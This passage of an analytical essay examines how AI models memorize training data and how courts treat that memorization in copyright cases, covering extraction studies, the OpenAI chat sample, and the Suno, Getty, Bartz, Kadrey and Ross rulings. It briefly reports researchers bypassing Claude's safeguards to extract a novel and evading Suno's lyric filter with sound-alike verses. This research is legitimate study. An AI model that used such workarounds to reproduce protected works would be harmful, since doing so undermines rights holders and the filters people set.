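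Extraction of the control, a novel published in July 2025, failed on all four models. Extraction also failed for *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3. Each figure comes from a single run with settings that the researchers tuned separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorize. The researchers told the four companies about their findings 90 days before publishing, and the method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

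### Predictable text and near copies

A short match is weak evidence of memorization if the text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model exactly completed about 7.5 percent of ten-token endings from its training data. The rate for comparable endings outside its training data was about a quarter as high, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

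One proposed test compares each suspected passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. With 999 such controls and an accepted false alarm rate of 1 percent, the passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than the tenth most probable control. Anything in the prompt that makes copying easier also makes the controls more probable. For example, a chatbot that repeats whatever the user types does so equally well for text it was trained on and text it wasn't, so the test does not count this as memorization.

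Near access-freeness compares one text under two models, while the matched test compares two texts under one model. The matched test takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a second model, but it depends on finding a second text that is as predictable as the first.

Cooper and colleagues compared each book with one that Llama 3.1 70B had never seen. The resulting probability thresholds for 50-token passages lay between 10^-27 and 10^-21, so the earlier requirement of 0.1 percent was very cautious. A model can therefore memorize a passage that nobody could realistically extract by sampling. If it gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of about 10^-15. That is a million times the highest threshold, but a user would have to sample the model about a quadrillion times to see the text. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a passage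 extractable only if it is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

Requiring an exact match misses near-verbatim copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations within a few edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. This raised the share of Wikipedia sequences they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact words 14 percent of the time and one of three nearly identical versions, which a jury would probably treat alike, 36 percent of the time.

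### Twenty million chats

These experiments show what a determined tester can obtain, but the best evidence of what ordinary users receive comes from lawsuits against OpenAI. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing the company in federal court in Manhattan, and both sides have asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial.

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI filed its opposition to the publishers' motion (docket entry 2207). According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a notice on a site that tracks these cases, OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had reported this figure in September as a rate of 0.00012 percent, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also says there that the publishers'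 experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent, and that the longest copied passage had 43 words.

The publishers filed their own opposition on the same day (docket entry 2118). The summary in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) focuses on other points, such as the copying of whole articles for training and the burden of proof on market harm.

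In July, in the New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers accused OpenAI of misdescribing the searchable chat logs it already held, which they say forced them and the court to accept the sample of 20 million chats. They also accused it of obstructing the sampling, partly by deleting or compressing billions of conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports a further accusation that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search the content of ChatGPT's outputs. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers consider their claim about OpenAI's outputs not ready to be decided until the judge rules on sanctions. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported in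 November that the judge had accepted 56 outside briefs and would soon take up fair use.

If the sample is representative, the expected count, allowing for chance, is between about 15 and 36, a low rate at either end. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers' expert had predicted relevant outputs in 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200. "Relevant" covers more than verbatim copying, though, so the count of 24 does not show that the prediction was wrong.

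Targeted tests in the same lawsuit gave much higher figures. OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their text. Experts for three of the publisher groups sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that the public cannot use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each one's text.

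The main reason for the difference is that hardly any users ask for old news articles. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 could lead ChatGPT to reproduce a memorized passage, and that it does so in 12 percent of those conversations. Copying will then appear in 0.00012 percent of all conversations, but a tester who asks only such questions will see it 12 percent of the time. OpenAI has also trained its models to refuse such requests, and the publishers' experts used settings that ChatGPT does not offer.

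The chat figure is a percentage of conversations, while the experts' figures are percentages of articles and of their text. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, so 2 percent of those would be 120,000 articles, each reproduced in part. Newspaper archives are less likely than bestsellers to appear repeatedly on the web. PPC Land reports that two thirds of the Times articles date from before 1981, which may explain why the experts recovered so much less than Ahmed and colleagues did from *Harry Potter*.

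A low rate can still mean many copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, a rate of 24 in 20 million would mean 1,200 verbatim copies daily.

The chat logs are also relevant to Cohen's blameless users. Together, the two sides' opening reports found 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert reviewed them all and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63. In the other five, or about one conversation in 22 million, the user might have copied without knowing it. This count comes from one party's expert and covers only verbatim text, which is roughly the right thing to count for news reports, since they get thin protection, but leaves out a lot for novels.

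### Retellings, pictures and characters

Any measure of copied words must specify how long and how exact a match has to be. Ahmed and colleagues ignore matches under 100 words, so a model that perfectly recited the 50-word coat passage or a complete 50-word poem would score zero. Their method is more tolerant of small changes. If every third word of a 200-word passage were replaced, it would join the matching fragments and count about 134 words as copied.

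The news publishers use a stricter test to identify their articles in OpenAI's training data. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles for which at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The altered 200-word passage would score zero, because every three-word sequence in it contains a changed word. The publishers leave articles below the threshold to a jury. This seems a sensible use of a score, since it settles the clear cases without defining similarity.

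Scores of this kind do not detect a story retold in new words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet it wrote a scene in which the novel's Ser Waymar faces the Others with their swords of ice. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for all four models, the text that the score did not count often repeated characters, themes and plot elements from the book, though they did not measure how often.

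*CopyBench* (2024) tests language models for both literal and non-literal copying. Haviv and colleagues describe its results as showing that models wrote continuations that kept a book's distinctive characters, relationships and fictional world even when they reused none of its wording. For works with thick protection, these similarities are closer to what a court would examine than any count of matching words. But a test that counts shared events includes stock scenes along with original ones, so someone still has to filter out the unprotected material. Haviv and colleagues would use such benchmarks to guide developers and leave findings of infringement to courts.

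To check whether a generated image copies a training image, researchers usually compare the two images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network such as CLIP or DINO computes for each picture. Pictures that look alike get similar lists. By counting only very similar pairs as matches, researchers have confirmed that image generators can return particular training photographs with the same pose, lighting, background and framing. This strict standard suits photographs with thin copyright protection, which only near-identical copies infringe.

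Two images can also get a high embedding similarity score because they share something that nobody owns. Researchers have found that image generators memorize stock elements, such as the mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts, and Haviv and colleagues think copyright probably does not protect these elements.

Comparing an output with individual training pictures could miss a copied character. Haviv and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators drew recognisable copyrighted characters from prompts that did not name them. They also give their own example of a series of pictures showing Super Mario in different styles and scenes, none of which, as far as they know, was in the training data. Asking whether people recognise the character is closer to the legal test for characters, but people would also recognise Mario in a lawful parody.

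### Prior knowledge and the user's intent

Haviv and colleagues argue that successful extraction does not prove that a model contains a copy, because the attacker already knows the work, supplies part of it and recognises it when it appears. In its British lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty Images got Stable Diffusion to generate its trademark with prompts that exactly imitated the structure of its own captions. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. The scan contains information about the picture, but software trained on natural images fills in the gaps, so the experiment does not show that the brain contains a copy.

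Haviv and colleagues' second argument is that extraction shows only that a determined user could make an infringing copy with additional effort. They draw on a case about a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers, in which a US appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. They accept that some models do contain copies. A nearest-neighbour program, for instance, answers each question by looking up the most similar training example, so its parameters are the training data.

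Researchers who treat extraction as proof that a model contains the text reply that the text has to come from somewhere. Cooper and Grimmelmann write of memorized content that "there is nowhere else it could be" than in the model's parameters. The matched test supports this reply experimentally, because the attacker cannot extract unseen novels as easily as those in the training data, as she could if her own knowledge were the source of the text.

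The opening words that prompted the model to produce the whole of *Harry Potter* carry roughly 100 bits, while a novel of ordinary length carries about 600,000. The researchers supplied nothing else from the book except chapter headings, so the prior-knowledge objection fails in this case.

The objection that extraction is an impractical way to copy a book is stronger when a passage comes out only once in a thousand attempts, after the tester has typed the 50 tokens before it. To rebuild a book this way, she would need half of it to write the prompts and the other half to tell which outputs were right. Cooper and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody would realistically pirate a book like this.

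The user's intent affects who should be liable more than it affects what the weights contain. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the copy, and weaker when someone runs thousands of prompts to get one. Gemini and Grok returned most of *Harry Potter* for a few dollars without any trick, though the request was for the book's text. Scale complicates the question, because if a million people typed the opening of a passage that the model had a 0.1 percent chance of continuing, about a thousand would receive the rest without any special effort.

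The two sides have moved somewhat closer. Cooper and colleagues now call a text extractable only if it can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts, which is close to the ease of extraction that Lemley and Cooper expect judges to look for. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report what the attacker knew and to ask whether similar output would arise without access to the work, which is close to what the matched test estimates. But that test covers only wording, so it cannot show whether a model that retells *A Game of Thrones* learned the plot from the novel or from the many summaries of it.

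## Court rulings on memorization, similarity and fair use

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI companies of copyright infringement, according to Lemley and Cooper. In the cases decided so far, judges have looked at whether the plaintiff could get the model to reproduce her work, how the developer obtained its training data, and whether its product competes with the originals. Near access-freeness and differential privacy directly address only the first of these, reproduction.

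### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, has won two cases before the same chamber of the Munich Regional Court. In November 2025 the chamber ruled largely in its favour against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, ruled out coincidence and concluded that the model had memorized them. Thyagarajan reports that the judges also refused to shift liability to users who type simple prompts. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

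On July 31, 2026, the chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from short requests. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026) lists 176 identical prompts for one song, 124 for another and between 4 and 14 for each of the rest, for a total of 338. GEMA said other outputs infringed too and that it had picked the clearest ones for the court.

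The judges refused to hear experts and compared the recordings with the originals themselves. According to PPC Land, they recognised the songs even where the generated tune had a minor sixth instead of a major sixth. Because the prompts had not specified the tune, they inferred that it came from the model. They defined memorization as the parameters taking in at least part of a work's content, not merely patterns and correlations. They compared the model with an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail but still holds a copy. Haviv and colleagues' comparison of a model with an encrypted PDF fits this case badly, because the "key" was a song's own lyrics, which any fan can type.

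Suno argued that its parameters had too little room for even 1 percent of the training data, so it was implausible that they contained these six songs. That estimate may well be right, but the model could still contain them, because Suno trained on millions of recordings and a tenth of a percent of one million is a thousand songs. To explain why the model would have memorized these six, the judges cited research that links memorization to repetition, and Suno itself had said that its data can contain several versions of a work.

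A valid guarantee covering each composition would probably have prevented the matches. Suppose a chorus has 30 notes, and a model trained without the song, given its lyrics, gets each note right with probability 0.3. If judges would recognise the tune from 27 correct notes, that model produces a recognisable chorus about once in 90 billion attempts. Near access-freeness with k = 20 bits would then limit the real model to about once in 86,000 attempts. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA's prompts produced 352 recordings, at least one of which matched. A guarantee covering each recording would have helped much less, because a comparison model trained without one version of "Forever Young" could learn the tune from the others.

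Even if Suno had kept the tunes out of its outputs, it would still have faced the claim about the model itself. The order bars Suno from storing the songs in its parameters on servers in Germany, and each breach can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros. With a method like CP-Fuse, Suno could have combined two models so that users never heard "Daddy Cool" while one model still stored it. GEMA would have struggled to prove the storage, but on the judges' reasoning the storage would still have infringed copyright. Differential privacy limits what the weights store, so it fits this part of the ruling better.

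EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved the rights. The judges held that this exception does not cover works that stay in the model. They added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorization, the exception does not allow them to train on protected works at all. A developer with a proven limit on memorization could answer that objection. The exception would not have covered Suno anyway, because it copied the songs from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier and so had no lawful access.

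The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public. In German law, this requires that people can get a work at a time of their choosing, and the judges held that someone who may need 176 prompts cannot do that. They instead found an infringement of a broader right to communicate works to the public. The difficulty of extraction did not affect their finding that the model contained the songs. The judgment is not final, and JUVE Patent reports that Suno is considering an appeal.

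### Stable Diffusion in the English High Court

A week before the OpenAI ruling in Munich, the English High Court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claims about training and outputs. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, writing that the model weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

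The Munich court and the High Court disagree less than it seems. The Munich judges had a recognisable copy of every song in front of them, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty's remaining argument was that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. Getty was therefore not trying to prove to the High Court that Stable Diffusion had memorized a particular photograph. Researchers have extracted training photographs from image generators, so the High Court's finding about Stable Diffusion is weak evidence about image models in general.

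The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports Getty's argument that the model is an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Stability won without a formal guarantee. If Getty's argument succeeds on appeal, a guarantee may not help, because a developer who trains a model with differential privacy still copies the photographs, even if the model memorizes none of them.

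### What US courts have left open

Lemley and Cooper write that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), judges rejected only the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann count memorized works as copies even if they are hard to extract. Lemley and Cooper predict that judges will consider how easily a user can extract the work, though they call that result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

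Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since it writes out nearly the whole book from a few opening words. The test is harder to apply to the songs in Suno. A free user gets ten tracks a day and would need about five weeks to make 352, but a subscriber pays 10 dollars for 500 tracks and could make 352 for about 7 dollars.

A test of this kind would suit an output guarantee fairly well, because a developer could try to prove that extraction takes an unrealistic number of attempts. The proof would have to cover whatever the developer distributes, so it couldn't rely on a filter if she released the weights.

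### Training on books

Most US rulings so far concern the copies that developers make to train models. The main defence in these cases is fair use, and the absence of infringing outputs has helped defendants a great deal.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that training the models behind Claude on books was fair use. He assumed that the models had memorized the books. This assumption did not change the result, because the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing text, and Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that the case would be different if users had received copies.

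In *Bartz*, Anthropic's filters helped it about as much as a formal guarantee could have, but only because nobody in the case challenged them. Later plaintiffs may well do so. Ahmed and colleagues have since bypassed Claude's safeguards and recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter*. If an author, unlike the *Bartz* plaintiffs, could show such copying in court, a proven limit on outputs would help the defendant much more than a filter.

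Alsup ruled against Anthropic on a different question, holding that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to settle this claim, which did not depend on any property of the finished models, for at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta also won on fair use. Even prompts designed to draw out training text produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general.

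That caution looks right, because Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, but most of *Harry Potter*. The court's finding that Llama gives no meaningful access to the books therefore holds for Kadrey's novel but not for J. K. Rowling's. A formal guarantee would have made no difference in the case Meta won, but it would matter in a suit by a bestselling author.

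The Munich judges applied US law to Suno's training because it took place in the United States, so they had to address *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. They distinguished both rulings because Suno's outputs were recognisable copies. SKW Schwarz reports that they found all four fair-use factors against Suno. But they wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data", and that refusing fair use here would not stand in the way of progress. A guarantee that kept recognisable songs out of the outputs would have removed their main reason for departing from the American rulings, although the way Suno obtained the recordings would still have counted against it.

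The judges' reasoning on market harm is less convincing. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges thought the effect on the market was evident even if only one prompt in 176 yields a similar song. That would be about 12,600 copies if every visitor made one such request. But GEMA's rates apply to people who type in the original lyrics of one of these songs. GEMA cited forum posts to argue that this was common, but few visitors may do it. Similarly, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats, a much lower rate than in tests that deliberately prompt for them.

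The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It thought there was a strong argument that copying a model's weights infringes where the model can output material substantially similar to its training data. It also thought that effective guardrails against infringing outputs favour the developer on fair use, though it treated them as one consideration among several. The report does not bind judges, but it is the clearest official support for giving output controls some legal weight, and a proven bound should count at least as much as an ordinary filter.

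### Ross Intelligence

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the defendant, Ross Intelligence, even though its outputs copied nothing protected. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a non-generative search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question and got back passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy.

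To train the system, Ross commissioned about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, some of which answered it well and others badly. The contractors wrote many of the questions from headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors add to opinions in the company's Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a three-judge panel on September 29, 2026 that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. Its advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched to Ross.

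Ross's search engine satisfied a stricter output guarantee than near access-freeness provides, because it could not show anyone a sentence that Thomson Reuters owned. Ross based its appeal partly on this, asking whether fair use protects training for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs", as worded in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. In the Third Circuit, fair use now does not protect such training by a company that sells a direct substitute. Differential privacy would not have helped Ross either, because it limits how much the trained system depends on any one headnote, and the contractors had already copied the headnotes into the memos.

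The trial judge's method of proving copying resembles the use of a safe model, though. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo question and with the opinion the headnote summarised. The opinion showed what somebody who had never seen the headnote would have had to work with. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that the contractors had copied.

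Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance says the judges got merger wrong, the doctrine behind the ruling on sweepstakes rules. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision is bad news for companies such as OpenAI. Montgomery-Reeves described the case as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", which suggests a narrower reading. A general-purpose chatbot is not a copy of any one publisher's product, but its developer can no longer assume that outputs free of copied text will protect it from liability.

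*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) notes that Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. A limit on outputs cannot prevent that harm, because the owner loses the licence fee when the developer copies the work into the training set. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument in the book cases. Chhabria called it circular, since an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. However, such markets now exist. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* mentions that GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files shortly before the Suno judgment.

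### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had overlooked their best argument, market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new novels, which compete with the originals for readers without copying them. He expected developers to lose many cases on this argument, but the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta won. The Copyright Office accepted the same theory in its report and acknowledged that it was entering uncharted territory.

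Suppose readers buy 100,000 copies a year of novels about widows, spread evenly over 1,000 titles. If people use a model to publish 9,000 more and total sales stay the same, the average title sells 10 copies instead of 100. With sales still spread evenly, a novelist who wrote one of the original titles loses 90 percent of her income from it, even though no new book copies her sentences, characters or plot.

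Near access-freeness does not prevent market dilution, because a model trained without any one novel can flood the market just as well. Differential privacy for each novel does not prevent it either, because the model can learn to write such books from what thousands of them have in common. A guarantee that prevented it would have to cover all the novels together, and the model would then learn very little, as with the thousands of Snoopy pictures.

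A developer might use the comparison to argue that leaving out the plaintiff's book would have changed nothing. That defence would probably fail, because the fourth fair-use factor also takes into account what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so the court can consider the copying of all the novels at once. A better defence would compare against a safe model trained only on licensed and public-domain text. If people could publish almost as many saleable novels with that model, most of the dilution would have happened without the copying. Nobody seems to have tried this in court, and the result would depend on how good the licensed model is.

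The more basic disagreement is about whether dilution counts as harm at all. Alsup thought it does not, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria replied that a class of schoolchildren is nothing like a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. Alsup's view fits traditional copyright principles better, since a new spy novel that takes no expression from older ones is lawful however many readers it wins. But Chhabria's view has good support in the text of the statute, which requires judges to weigh the effect of the use on the market, and here the use is the copying that made the model possible. No appeals court has chosen between the two views. The Third Circuit did not need to, because Ross had built a substitute for one particular product.

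### The OpenAI cases

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan oversees about a dozen combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI, several of them also against Microsoft. He may soon have to rule on fair use and related claims, because motions before him since September 2026 ask him to decide them without a trial. According to Hendrix, the companies say their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them, and the publishers say the companies made competing products by copying the works without a licence.

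OpenAI uses its low counts of verbatim text to argue that ChatGPT does not replace the newspapers. The publishers dispute how the sample of chats was produced, and their main claim is that OpenAI copied whole articles for training, which they can prove without any outputs. A formal guarantee would have strengthened OpenAI's argument, because a proven limit would not depend on a disputed sample. It would not have helped against the claim over training copies, which accounts for most of the potential damages. US law sets a normal minimum of 750 dollars in statutory damages for each infringed work, or about 8 billion dollars for the roughly 10.8 million articles in dispute. Stein could count a whole newspaper issue as one work, which would lower the figure considerably.

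Stein let the news publishers' claims about outputs go forward in April 2025 and the authors' claims that October. In the authors' case, he thought a jury could find a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. The summary retold the plot in new words, so a test for verbatim copying would score it at zero. Near access-freeness would probably allow it too, because a model trained without the novel could learn the plot from the many summaries online. If a jury did find the summary substantially similar, OpenAI could meet both criteria and still infringe.

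Plaintiffs still have to show similarity in particular outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a judge in California dismissed the claim that everything a model writes infringes the books it was trained on. The ruling helps developers of near access-free models, because if every output infringed, limiting similarity would not protect a developer who had trained on a protected book.

### Answers drawn from live web pages

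The first generative-AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice mainly concerns copying that happens after training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot answers questions with material it retrieves from the publisher's news sites. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, recommended that it rule only on the retrieval part of the case. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and offered only provisional views on training. According to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), fetching and reusing articles for answers can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

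His advice does not bind the Court. If the judges follow it, a training guarantee will be irrelevant to this kind of claim. Even if Google trained Gemini with perfect privacy, or never trained it on news articles, the chatbot could still copy an article it had just fetched. Near access-freeness also permits this if the fetched article counts as part of the prompt. Google would need a licence or a limit on how much of the article Gemini repeats.

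### What defendants have offered instead

None of these rulings was based on near access-freeness or differential privacy, and published accounts of the cases mention no developer who offered a court either guarantee. Anthropic and Suno pointed to filters, Meta to failed attempts at extraction, and OpenAI to a sample of real conversations. Suno also relied on the arithmetic about storage. A company that wanted to rely on differential privacy in court would have had to train the disputed model that way from the start and accept a loss of capability, as Google did with VaultGemma.

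Suno told the court that its filter reliably blocks copyrighted lyrics that users type in word for word. GEMA replied that Suno had introduced the filter only after the lawsuit began. The judges cited a study by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno's model nonsense verses that sounded like the original lyrics, with the same rhymes and rhythm, and got music closely resembling the original songs. A filter that looks for the real words would miss such verses, but a proven bound that holds for every prompt would cover them, as long as the developer had found every version of each song in the training data.
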